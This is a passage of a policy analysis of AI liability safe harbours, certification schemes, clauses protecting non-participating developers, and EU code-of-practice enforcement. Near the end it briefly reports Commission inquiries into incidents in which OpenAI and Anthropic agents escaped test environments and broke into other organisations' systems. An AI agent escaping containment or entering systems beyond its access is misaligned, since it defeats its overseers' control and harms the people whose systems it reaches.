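Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Fryc, it gives developers and deployers (the businesses that put AI systems to use) an affirmative defence if they comply with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or another recognised framework. The defence applies when the state attorney general enforces the Act, so it doesn't stop an injured person from suing for negligence. The NIST framework describes how to manage risks but doesn't limit how dangerous a model can be, so a company could follow it and still release a hazardous product.

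Colorado passed a more elaborate version and then repealed it before it took effect. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a developer that followed the rules for high-risk systems would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if the attorney general sued it. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, a company would also have had an affirmative defence if it found and fixed the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and otherwise complied with a framework such as NIST's.

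Colorado would also have required deployers to run a risk management programme, so this was not a pure reward scheme. A deployer that ignored the frameworks would have broken the law as well as losing the defence.

The Colorado AI Act's replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), provides that compliance is not a defence to a violation of any other law. Companies get 60 days to correct most violations before the attorney general sues, but only until 2030. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) argues that losing the affirmative defences matters less than it seems, because the new duties are clearer. A company needs a defence less when it can easily tell whether it has complied. The governor signed the law on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI developer xAI delays it, according to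 Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would protect a developer from lawsuits over errors that its AI makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to:

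- publish a model card, which describes the model's training data, test results, limitations and safeguards;
- publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, apart from trade secrets unrelated to safety;
- tell professionals about the model's known limitations and the ways it fails;
- update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault.

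A developer that made an update late would lose its immunity only if the delay caused the harm. The immunity also would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill would override state law on the claims it covers.

The RISE Act mainly rewards disclosure. A developer could qualify by describing a fault accurately without fixing it, as long as leaving it in place wasn't reckless. The bill would do little about misuse by criminals, because it covers only professional services. It was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*, and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

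Some state proposals are closer to Ball's. Fryc describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would protect developers from product liability lawsuits if they test and audit their systems and report foreseeable risks to the attorney general. An early version of California's SB 813 also included a presumption (see the next section).

### What the protection is worth

Legal protection is worth only the liability it removes. Leaving aside lawyers' fees, its yearly value to a developer is

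chance of a judgment × size of the judgment × share of the cost that the protection removes.

A developer with a 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion judgment expects to pay $20 million a year, so full protection is worth that much to it. A safer developer with a 0.1% chance would gain only $2 million. If joining costs $5 million, only the riskier developer applies.

Legal protection, unlike a flat payment, is worth the most to developers that expect the most liability. The table shows how much the form of protection matters for these two developers.

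| Protection against a $2 billion judgment | Yearly value to the riskier developer | Yearly value to the safer developer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care, which courts already accept | $0 | $0 |
| Presumption that halves the chance of losing | $10 million | $1 million |
| Full safe harbour | $20 million | $2 million |
| Safe harbour only for harm below $500 million | $0 | $0 |
| Developer pays only the first $500 million | $15 million | $1.5 million |

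The fourth row is one of the weaker versions Ball suggests. It would preserve lawsuits after a catastrophe, so it offers nothing to a developer who mainly fears one. He also suggests a presumption of reasonable care above the threshold, which would keep some of the reward. The last row does the opposite of the fourth, leaving the developer liable for smaller harms and capping what it pays for large ones.

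The riskier developer applies only because it expects the courts to make it pay. If judges decide that developers aren't responsible for strangers' misuse, the reward is worth nothing. A start-up with $100 million in assets can't lose more than that, so protection from the same 1% risk is worth at most $1 million to it, even though its model could do $2 billion of damage. A state safe harbour is also worth less than a federal one. If a tenth of the riskier developer's expected liability arises under one state's law, protection in that state is worth $2 million, which is less than the cost of joining.

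A legislature could make legal protection more valuable by first increasing developers' liability. Suppose it makes developers liable for misuse however careful they were, and the safer developer's chance of a judgment rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. Protection is now worth $10 million to that developer, so it spends the $5 million needed to join. But its expected liability was only $2 million before the change, and staying out would now cost it an expected $8 million more than it did then. Raising a registration fee and then offering participants a discount penalises firms that stay out in the same way.

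### When a demanding standard keeps the riskier firm out

The riskier developer applied in the example because joining cost both developers the same. In practice, a developer may be riskier partly because it does less testing, so it would need to do more work to join.

Suppose a demanding standard requires $30 million a year of new work from the riskier developer but only $1 million from the safer one. The riskier developer won't spend $30 million to avoid a $20 million liability. The safer one joins because it gets protection worth $2 million for $1 million, so the scheme protects the developer that needed to change least.

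With a lenient standard, the riskier developer joins but may get $20 million of protection for little more than paperwork. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a US government report on holding AI companies accountable, cites a warning about "liability-washing", in which companies commission audits mainly to avoid being sued. To improve the riskier developer's practices, the standard has to require substantial work that costs the developer less than $20 million.

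Full protection can also discourage precautions that the standard doesn't require. Suppose the riskier developer could cut its chance of causing a $2 billion loss from 1% to 0.7% with a new safeguard that costs $2 million a year. Without protection, the safeguard saves $6 million in expected liability, so the developer buys it. With a full safe harbour, the safeguard saves nothing in liability. Under a presumption that halves the developer's chance of losing in court, the safeguard still saves $3 million, so the developer buys it. Ball's exceptions might not help, because failing to buy a worthwhile safeguard could be ordinary carelessness, which his safe harbour covers.

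### Injured people pay for the reward

The hospital in the earlier example didn't agree to the developer's immunity and may never have used its products. If the developer was careless, it seems unfair for the hospital to bear the loss. NTIA reports that few commenters on its inquiry discussed safe harbours, but some of them doubted that AI companies should have one for harm their systems cause. The agency recommended consulting the people who might be injured as well as the companies that would benefit.

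Victims would lose less than the developers gain. Ball cites estimates that about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, with the rest going to legal fees and other costs. If the riskier developer expects to pay $20 million a year, its immunity would cost victims about $10 million a year.

Victims can still sue the person who misused the model, but this helps little if that person is an anonymous criminal or has no money. Suing someone other than the developer is more useful under the RISE Act, because a patient could still sue the doctor who relied on a faulty AI system, and doctors usually have insurance. But the patient would need to show that the doctor was at fault.

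A better reply is that certification could prevent many of the injuries. Suppose the riskier developer causes an expected $20 million of harm a year and victims recover $10 million of it. With a full safe harbour they recover nothing, so they are better off on average only if certification reduces the harm by more than half. The required reduction is smaller if victims recover little now, which may be true of many AI harms because, as NTIA explains, people often can't prove that an AI system harmed them or don't know that it did. If victims now recover only a fifth of their losses, certification has to reduce the harm by more than 20%. However, the people who are still injured would get nothing, even if victims were better off on average.

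Ramakrishnan also argues that relying on lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A developer that finds a danger has created evidence that a claimant may use against it. Colorado's original affirmative defence partly addressed this by rewarding companies that looked for violations and fixed them. But Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence should remain the main basis for lawsuits against developers, rather than be replaced by voluntary certification. He thinks the government or independent experts also need the power to oversee development in advance.

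A compensation fund could answer the objection more directly. Ball notes that the federal programme for people injured by vaccines delivers about 85% of its money to victims. At that rate, a fund would need about $11.8 million to pay victims the $10 million they would have received from the courts. The riskier developer could contribute the whole amount, spend $5 million on joining, and still be about $3 million better off. The fund might cost more, because people who couldn't have won a lawsuit would also apply. Each developer's contribution would have to depend on its risk, or developers would have no reason to be careful.

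Until there is good evidence that a standard prevents harm, a presumption of care or a cap on very large judgments is easier to justify than full immunity. Either leaves victims some chance of compensation and gives developers a reason to take precautions that the standard omits.

### Non-participants when their rivals have protection

A safe harbour doesn't change the legal duties of a developer that stays out, but it can change whom victims sue. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Anthropic and Alibaba. If Manus injured someone, he argues, Anthropic would be the easiest target because of its wealth, whether or not it was the most to blame. If Anthropic were immune, the victim would have more reason to sue the start-up.

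Giving a certified company immunity could leave an uncertified start-up worse off than before. Suppose a court awards a victim $100 million and finds the two companies equally at fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from either company, which can then recover half from the other. If the certified company is immune, the start-up may have to pay the whole $100 million instead of $50 million.

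The statute can prevent this by making each company liable only for its own share of the fault. Colorado's new law similarly requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases. But under this rule, the victim of the $100 million injury would receive only $50 million. To protect both the victim and the non-participant, the certified company or a compensation fund would have to pay the other half.

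Non-participants may also lose some sales. The riskier developer gains $15 million a year after paying to join, which is 1.5% of revenue if it sells $1 billion of AI services. It could use that money to undercut an uncertified rival, though Arbel's 10% credit for customers would give it a much larger advantage.

A firm that stays out remains close to the position it would be in without the scheme if the statute limits its liability to its own share of the fault and nothing else about its lawsuits changes. The second condition is harder to guarantee, because courts may start to treat the certifiers' standards as the level of care they expect from every developer. The statute would need explicit wording to prevent this.

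## Writing the clauses that protect firms that stay out

A legislature can try to stop courts from holding non-participants to a scheme's standards by adding a non-participation clause, which protects firms from liability or worse treatment for staying out. Four American laws contain such wording, but none would fully protect an AI developer.

### Health data security

The clearest wording is in a 2021 amendment to the HITECH Act, a federal law on electronic health records. American hospitals, health insurers and their contractors must already follow the HIPAA Security Rule, which sets basic requirements for protecting patients' data. The amendment, *H. R. 7898* (U.S. Congress, 2020), rewards them for also adopting recognised security practices, such as guidelines from NIST. Each organisation chooses which qualifying practices to adopt.

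Under section 17941 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, a hospital that has had such practices in place for at least 12 months may receive a lower fine, an earlier end to an audit or milder settlement terms. The health secretary must consider the practices but doesn't have to grant any of these benefits.

Two provisions protect a hospital that doesn't adopt the practices. Under the first, the section gives the secretary no authority to respond to missing practices by increasing fines or the "length, extent or quantity of audits". Under the second, nothing in the section makes a hospital liable "for electing not to engage" in the practices.

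Suppose two hospitals commit the same violation, for which the usual fine is $100,000. The secretary may reduce the fine to $60,000 for the hospital with recognised practices, but can't use the section to fine the other hospital $140,000. But the section doesn't define the usual fine, so the department could raise it for everyone and then give participants a discount. That would penalise staying out, as the discounted registration fee did in an earlier example. A new clause could prevent this by measuring increases from the fines in force on a stated date.

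The phrase "nothing in this section" leaves a larger gap because it limits only the effect of that section. The secretary has powers under other laws, and a patient who sues for negligence relies on state law. In *Byrne v. Avery Center for Obstetrics and Gynecology* (2014), the Connecticut Supreme Court held that HIPAA's rules could help define the standard of care in a state lawsuit, even though patients can't sue under HIPAA. A patient's lawyer could try to argue the same about the recognised practices.

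The U.S. Code also preserves the secretary's power to enforce the Security Rule, so a hospital can skip the optional practices without penalty only if it meets the compulsory minimum. This works well in health care because the minimum is in a written rule. For much of AI development, the only minimum is reasonable care, which a jury defines after an accident.

### How SB 813 lost its reward

California's SB 813 originally offered a large reward but did not protect firms that stayed out. Amendments added some protection for those firms and removed almost all of the reward before the governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026.

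The 26 March 2025 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been an affirmative defence against all claims except those of intentional misconduct. The bill had no provision on uncertified developers, so ordinary negligence law would have applied to them.

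The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff objected in *SB 813* (2025), their analysis for an April hearing, that the defence would protect careless companies. They gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't hold either the company or the software's developer liable for negligence. The Consumer Attorneys of California added that courts could already take a company's compliance with good standards into account.

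The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025), a claimant could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Testimony from one expert witness might therefore have been enough.

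Even this weak reward was gone by January 2026. The bill summary in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) includes no presumption, and it gives a new state commission the job of designating auditors, now called independent verification organisations (IVOs). TechNet, an industry group, complained that the framework lacked "clear incentives". In 2025 Sen. Jerry McNerney's office had said that certified developers would be eligible for legal protections. When the governor signed the bill, the office described the framework as voluntary and listed no such benefit.

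The wording that helps non-participants came later. By June 2026 the bill included a provision that it did not create liability "solely" for failing to meet one of its standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The committee's July amendments added a sentence on completed audits, but the bill still had no provision making audits optional. The California Chamber of Commerce asked whether the commission's standards would be advice or "de facto regulatory benchmarks".

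The legislature dropped the commission before passing the bill and gave its remaining work to the Government Operations Agency. In the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, section 8898.4 contains three provisions that matter to a developer deciding whether to stay out:

- The chapter does not establish liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard" under it.
- The chapter does not require a developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit "as a condition of developing, deploying, or operating" AI in California.
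- In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that someone has audited it under one of the chapter's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

### What section 8898.4 leaves open

California courts presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute or regulation meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. Because of the word "solely" in the clause, a claimant can't use that presumption to win just by showing that a developer missed one of SB 813's standards.

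But the claimant can still use the missed standard along with other evidence. Suppose a developer skipped a recommended test for whether its model helps with cyberattacks, ignored an engineer's warning and brought forward the release date. The jury might have excused ignoring the warning and releasing early if it hadn't also heard about the test. The HITECH amendment's liability provision doesn't include the word "solely", so it gives the claimant less room for this argument, although it too leaves other law unchanged.

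It is also unclear which standards the clause covers. Earlier versions of SB 813 had the commission write standards for AI systems, so identifying them would have been easy. The enacted law instead has the agency write criteria for auditors, consider existing standards and convene working groups to help identify standards. A court may have to decide whether a document the agency merely considered counts as a standard under the chapter.

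The audit provision limits only what the chapter itself requires, so another California law could still make audits compulsory. A state agency could also require an audit before buying a system, since the developer could keep operating in California without that contract.

Either side can use the sentence on completed audits, though it seems written to benefit participants. It applies to "the fact that an audit has been performed", whatever the auditor found. If the auditor reported a dangerous fault and the developer left it unfixed, the claimant would want the jury to know. A developer that expects bad results may therefore have a legal reason to avoid the audit that a reward scheme should encourage.

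SB 813 has no provision on missing audits. A developer could argue that the legislature made completed audits relevant and deliberately left out missing ones. The claimant could reply that California courts admit relevant evidence unless a law excludes it, and that SB 813 does not exclude evidence of a missing audit. The claimant seems to have the better argument, although a judge can keep out evidence that would prejudice the jury more than it would help. Even if a judge admits it, a missing audit will prove little in 2027, because the agency has until 1 January 2028 to set its criteria and a developer may have no designated IVO to hire before then.

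SB 813 does help non-participants by making them harder to identify. The 2025 version required certifiers to report on the developers they had certified. Under the enacted law, the IVOs' annual reports cover their own methods, funding and governance, so the state doesn't publish a list that would show who stayed out.

### Threat sharing and data breaches

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that share data about cyberattacks, expressly provides that nothing in it makes a company liable for choosing not to take part. The Act also creates no duty to share information, warn others or act on information received. An AI scheme could use similar wording to cover a developer that learns of a safety technique from a rival and decides not to adopt it.

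The Act goes further than the HITECH amendment on government money. It doesn't authorize federal agencies to require companies to share threat information as a condition of a grant, contract or purchase. An agency also can't use the Act to withhold its own threat information from companies that share nothing in return.

These limits have the same weakness as "nothing in this section", because an agency may have authority under another law. Defence contractors, for example, must report certain cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours under separate purchasing rules. A stronger clause would forbid the condition regardless of which law an agency relied on.

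The Act is in force, but it lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and is due to expire again in December 2026. Companies will keep their protection for sharing they did before it expires. It is less clear that they will keep their protection for deciding *not* to share, because the expiry provision refers to actions that the Act authorises, and such a decision may not be one. This probably makes little difference to liability, since an expired Act can't create any, but after expiry the limit on grant and contract conditions would no longer bind agencies.

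Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 offers a larger reward. A business can use its cybersecurity programme as an affirmative defence if someone sues it in tort for failing to prevent a data breach. The programme must be written and reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. What counts as reasonable depends on the size and resources of the business and the sensitivity of its data, so a small firm doesn't need the same programme as a bank.

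Ohio's legislature also declared that the Act does not create a minimum cybersecurity standard or impose liability on businesses that don't comply. The reference to a minimum standard is useful against a claimant's most likely argument, that the Act shows what every reasonable business should do. But the legislature put the declaration in a part of the Act outside Ohio's permanent code, so a lawyer could easily miss it. A claimant can also rely on NIST's framework directly, since it exists independently of the Act.

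The table compares the protection in the four laws.

| Protection for a firm that stays out | HITECH amendment | SB 813 | 2015 sharing Act | Ohio Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability under the law itself | Yes | Partly, because of "solely" | Yes | Yes |
| No higher fines or extra audits under the law | Yes | No | No | No |
| No conditions on grants and contracts under the law | No | No | Yes | No |
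| No liability under other laws | No | No | No | No |
| No use of the firm's absence as evidence | No | No | No | No |

The last two rows matter most to an AI developer, because an injured person would normally sue under general tort law rather than under the scheme.

### How a voluntary standard becomes the standard of care

In a negligence case, the claimant's expert might testify that a published standard recommends a certain test, that the developer didn't run it and that the test would have revealed the fault. The standard isn't law, but the jury can accept it as a description of reasonable care.

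Fryc cites two cases in which courts accepted this kind of evidence. In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), a child was hurt on a school playground in South Carolina. The trial judge excluded national playground safety guidelines that didn't bind the school district, but the appeals court held that the jury should have heard about them. In *Cook v. Royal Caribbean Cruises* (2012), a federal court in Florida described advisory guidelines as admissible on the standard of care but "not conclusive". SB 813's sentence on completed audits uses nearly the same words, so it probably changes little in practice.

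A claimant could make the same argument without a reward scheme, but a scheme makes it more persuasive, because the government will have chosen or approved the standard and the reward will have led more developers to follow it.

Courts can also find a firm careless for doing what most of its industry does. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the two boats' owners liable because radios were cheap and useful.

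A non-participation clause therefore can't protect a developer from every claim over a missing precaution, and it shouldn't try to. The developer from the first section could spend $10 million on tests that would spare other people an expected $20 million in harm. A claimant could argue from those figures alone that a reasonable firm would have run the tests. The developer faced the risk of such a claim before the scheme existed, so it is part of the baseline. The clause only has to remove the extra risk that comes from staying out.

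That extra risk also arises under strict liability, where a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product however careful it was. Fryc reports that most American courts consider industry standards when they decide whether a product is defective, but a minority don't. He cites *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2021), a Pennsylvania case about a scaffold, in which the court excluded the manufacturer's evidence that it had met the standards. That ruling hurt the manufacturer, but it suggests that courts can try a product safety case without this evidence.

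Standards also affect punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. Following a standard usually, but not always, helps a company show good faith. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), which Fryc cites, the company had followed industry standards but knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn people or fix it. A claimant might argue that a developer's refusal to join a safety scheme shows a similar disregard for danger. A clause that covers only negligence would not block this argument.

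### Whether a jury should hear that a firm stayed out

The safer developer in the previous section had a 0.1% yearly chance of a $2 billion judgment, or an expected cost of $2 million a year. If juries find against it 50% more often when they learn that it declined a certificate, the expected cost rises to $3 million. The developer is then $1 million a year below its baseline, though it is just as careful as before. If joining costs $5 million, the extra $1 million still wouldn't persuade it to join.

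A legislature could prevent this by barring the jury from hearing that the developer stayed out. American evidence law already has a similar rule for insurance. Under Rule 411 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use the fact that someone had or lacked liability insurance to prove that they were careless, but a court may admit it for another purpose, such as showing that a witness is biased.

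How much claimants lose depends on how much a firm's absence reveals about its care. The illustrative figures below assume that half of all developers are careful and half are careless, and that careful developers are more likely to join.

| Stage of the scheme | Careful developers that join | Careless developers that join | Chance that a non-participant is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 20% | 10% | 53% |
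| Established | 90% | 40% | 86% |

When the scheme is new, learning that a developer hasn't joined should barely change a jury's mind, so excluding that evidence does little harm to claimants' cases. Once most careful developers have joined, staying out is much stronger evidence of carelessness. Even then, 14% of non-participants are careful, and if courts admitted that evidence, they would risk losing lawsuits because of what other non-participants do. A court should give more weight to what the particular developer did.

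A complete ban on evidence about non-participation could hurt claimants, who often can't find out what a developer did without expensive legal work. The absence of a certificate is free evidence for someone who can't afford to search a laboratory's internal records. The developer's reasons for staying out may matter even more. If an executive wrote that the company should avoid an audit because its model would fail a test for helping to make weapons, the message shows that she knew about the danger, and a complete ban could keep it out of court.

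A better rule would stop the claimant from using the developer's absence to prove carelessness, but would still let the claimant prove the facts behind that absence. The court could admit the executive's message with the reference to the audit removed. The claimant could also show that the developer never ran the test, that the test was cheap and that it would have found the fault.

The legislature will find it harder to decide whether an expert may refer to the scheme's own standard. If the standard already existed, as NIST's framework does, claimants could have used it without the scheme. If certifiers wrote it for the scheme, presenting it as an official measure of reasonable care would leave non-participants worse off. The legislature could forbid that while letting an expert explain the technical reasons for a precaution. Because the expert couldn't simply point to the standard, claimants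 would probably have to pay for longer testimony.

This rule still wouldn't stop the standard of care from rising. If nine out of ten developers run a test because the government pays them to, a claimant can show that the test is common practice without mentioning the scheme. To exclude that evidence, a court would have to work out how many would have run the test without the reward, which seems impractical. A government should therefore promise only that courts won't count a firm's absence from the scheme against it, and shouldn't promise that the firm's liability will never change.

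If a certified developer and an uncertified start-up are defendants in the same trial, and the developer tells the jury about its certificate, the jury may notice that the start-up has none. The judge could tell jurors to draw no conclusion from that, but they may draw one anyway. Keeping all certificates out of the trial would be fairer to the start-up, but the developer would lose any reward that depends on showing its certificate in court.

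### What a full clause would contain

The following provisions combine the useful parts of the four laws and fill the main gaps:

1. A developer does not have to join the scheme, hold a certificate or undergo an audit in order to develop, sell or operate an AI system.
2. A decision to stay out, leave or not renew breaches no duty under this Act, any other statute or the common law.
3. A claimant may not use that decision to prove negligence, a product defect or grounds for punitive damages.
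4. A claimant may not present the scheme's standards as an official measure of reasonable care for developers outside it.
5. A claimant may still prove which precautions a developer took or omitted, and an expert may explain why a precaution was worthwhile.
6. A court may admit the decision for another purpose, such as correcting a developer's false claim to hold a certificate.
7. No agency may use any of its powers to raise a developer's fines or fees, or inspect it more often, because it stayed out. Increases count from a stated date before the government announced the scheme.
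8. No agency may make joining a condition of a grant, contract or other benefit that was open to the developer on that date.
9. These protections continue to cover decisions that developers made during the scheme, even if the scheme later ends.
10. Nothing in the clause excuses a developer from a duty that applies whether or not it joins.

The second provision provides most of the protection that "nothing in this section" lacks, but its reach depends on who enacts it. California can change its own negligence law, but it can't bind a Texas court applying Texas law. Congress could protect developers in every state by expressly overriding state law, as the RISE Act would for the claims it covers. States that want to set their own rules for AI lawsuits would probably object.

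A state also has to draft the third provision carefully, because federal courts hear many lawsuits under state law and normally follow their own rules of evidence. The provision is more likely to bind them if it is part of the state's law on liability. In *Barron v. Ford Motor Company of Canada* (1992), for example, a federal appeals court applied North Carolina's ban on evidence of an injured person's failure to wear a seat belt, because it considered the ban substantive law. Placing the third provision next to the second, under a heading on liability, would help a court reach the same conclusion.

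The eighth provision conflicts with any scheme that rewards participants with purchasing preferences. If participants get priority for government contracts, non-participants lose some contracts they could have won before. The legislature would have to choose another reward or write an exception, and writing an exception would mean admitting that the scheme can leave a non-participant below its baseline.

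The clause also has to cover a developer that applies and then fails its audit. The second provision should protect its decision not to try again, but the auditor's findings need a separate rule. If claimants can use the findings, developers that expect to fail won't apply, and those may be the developers that most need an audit. But excluding the findings may deprive an injured person of the best evidence that the developer knew about a fault. One compromise would be to admit the findings only if the developer doesn't fix the fault within 60 days. The deadline would give a developer a reason to act on bad results, but anyone the model injures during those 60 days would have to prove the fault some other way.

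## Checking how regulators, buyers and insurers treat firms that stay out

A clause that protects non-participants in court does little for them if regulators question them more often, government buyers turn them away or insurers won't cover them. Any of these can make a voluntary scheme almost compulsory. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a useful example because the European Commission has told companies in writing what to expect if they don't sign.

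### What signing the EU code changes

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required every company that provides general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. These duties apply whether or not a company signs the code.

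Following the code is one way to show compliance. Independent experts wrote it, and its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that doesn't follow it has to prove compliance some other way.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus on checking whether signatories keep to the code and will trust them more because they are open about their methods. It also promised to treat early signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time to carry out all their commitments. A signatory can withdraw at any time. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of signing for the duties in that chapter.

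A non-signatory has to report its measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission also expects the firm to explain why those measures are enough, for instance by comparing them with the code in a "gap analysis". The firm may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the firm complies.

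Every company faces the same maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under a code when setting a fine. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Like the HITECH amendment, the Act doesn't define a usual fine, so it would be hard to tell a discount for signatories from a surcharge on other companies.

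### Who signed and who refused

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies had signed the whole code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act (Kroet, 2025). But Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, announced that the company would sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which more than 180 organisations have joined.

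Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. It said at the time that other parts of the AI Act and the code would harm innovation, and that the copyright provisions overreached.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but the press had reported them by the 26th.)

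The Commission asked some developers about safety and security, specifically how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, said some providers didn't receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, as reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said it had chosen those that hadn't published a summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal enquiries.

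Only 21 companies had signed the copyright chapter, so at least ten of the recipients must not have signed it. The Commission's stated reason for choosing the recipients was what they had failed to publish or answer, so this doesn't show that it chose any of them for not signing. The Commission declined to name the recipients, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), and Meta didn't immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether it was one of them.

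The most pointed questions to become public went to two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 6 November, the Commission asked them for more details of incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

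There is therefore no public evidence that the Commission has treated non-signatories more harshly than signatories in similar circumstances. But without a list of recipients, outsiders can't compare the two groups properly, and four months is a short time in which to judge a regulator.

### An unavoidable cost or a penalty for refusing

The Commission can argue that lighter paperwork rewards companies that sign the code without penalising those that refuse. On this view, a company that refuses is in the same position as it would be if the code didn't exist, because every provider would then have to prove its compliance individually.

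*AI Act* (2025), by the law firm UGGC Avocats, takes a less generous view and says the Commission has announced stricter controls for companies that don't sign. Whether those controls amount to a penalty depends partly on what the AI Office does with the time it saves on signatories. Suppose it has enough staff to ask 1,000 questions a year, or 100 for each of ten providers. Eight providers sign, and it needs to ask each of them only 50. If it still asks the other two 100 each, the signatories are rewarded and the other two are no worse off. If it spends all the saved time on those two, they face 300 questions each, instead of the 100 they would have faced without the code.

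The code is also being used to judge companies that rejected it, which supports the penalty reading. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says the requests show that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Meta objected that some of the code's measures go beyond the law. If it has to explain every departure from the code, it may have to defend not doing things that the Act never required. However, the Commission mentions a gap analysis only as an example, so a company might be able to prove compliance by comparing its measures directly with the Act.

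On the evidence so far, the extra work for non-signatories looks more like a result of proving compliance individually than a penalty. To keep it that way, the AI Office could ask a non-signatory only for what signatories already supply under the code, unless it has another reason to investigate. A reviewer should then compare the number of items firms supply rather than the number of requests they receive. If a signatory supplies 40 items automatically and a non-signatory supplies the same 40 in reply to four requests, the burden is about the same. The AI Act has no equivalent of the HITECH amendment's limit on extra audits, so the AI Office would have to choose to limit its requests.

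Relaxing the checks on signatories too far would also be a mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the safety chapter before their agents broke into other organisations' systems, and Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI recommends concentrating on the few companies that build the most capable models. That would base scrutiny on risk and make a signature matter less.

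The Commission's defence does not apply to a pure reward scheme. The AI Office questions Meta because Meta has legal duties under the AI Act. If a scheme rewards a practice that no law requires, a firm that stays out has no compliance to prove, and a regulator that questioned it for staying out would be penalising it.

### Preferences and conditions in government purchasing

A government buyer can give participants extra points when it compares bids, which still lets a non-participant win if its product is good enough or cheap enough. If the buyer instead makes participation a condition of bidding, it excludes non-participants however good their offers are.

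Suppose an agency gives each bid up to 60 points for quality and 40 for price. The lowest bid gets all 40 price points, and a bid twice as high gets 20. A participant and a non-participant each offer an AI service for $10 million, so both get 40 points for price. The table shows two such tenders, before and after the agency adds 5 points for participants.

| | Close tender | Less close tender |
|---|---|---|
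| Non-participant's score | 44 + 40 = 84 | 48 + 40 = 88 |
| Participant's score without the preference | 41 + 40 = 81 | 41 + 40 = 81 |
| Participant's score with the preference | 86 | 86 |
| Winner without the preference | Non-participant | Non-participant |
| Winner with the preference | Participant | Non-participant |
| Winner if only participants may bid | Participant | Participant |

In the close tender, the non-participant could win the contract back by cutting its price below $9.5 million. At exactly $9.5 million, it would still get 40 price points, but the participant's would fall from 40 to 38 and the two would tie at 84. The preference therefore costs the non-participant either the contract or just over $500,000.

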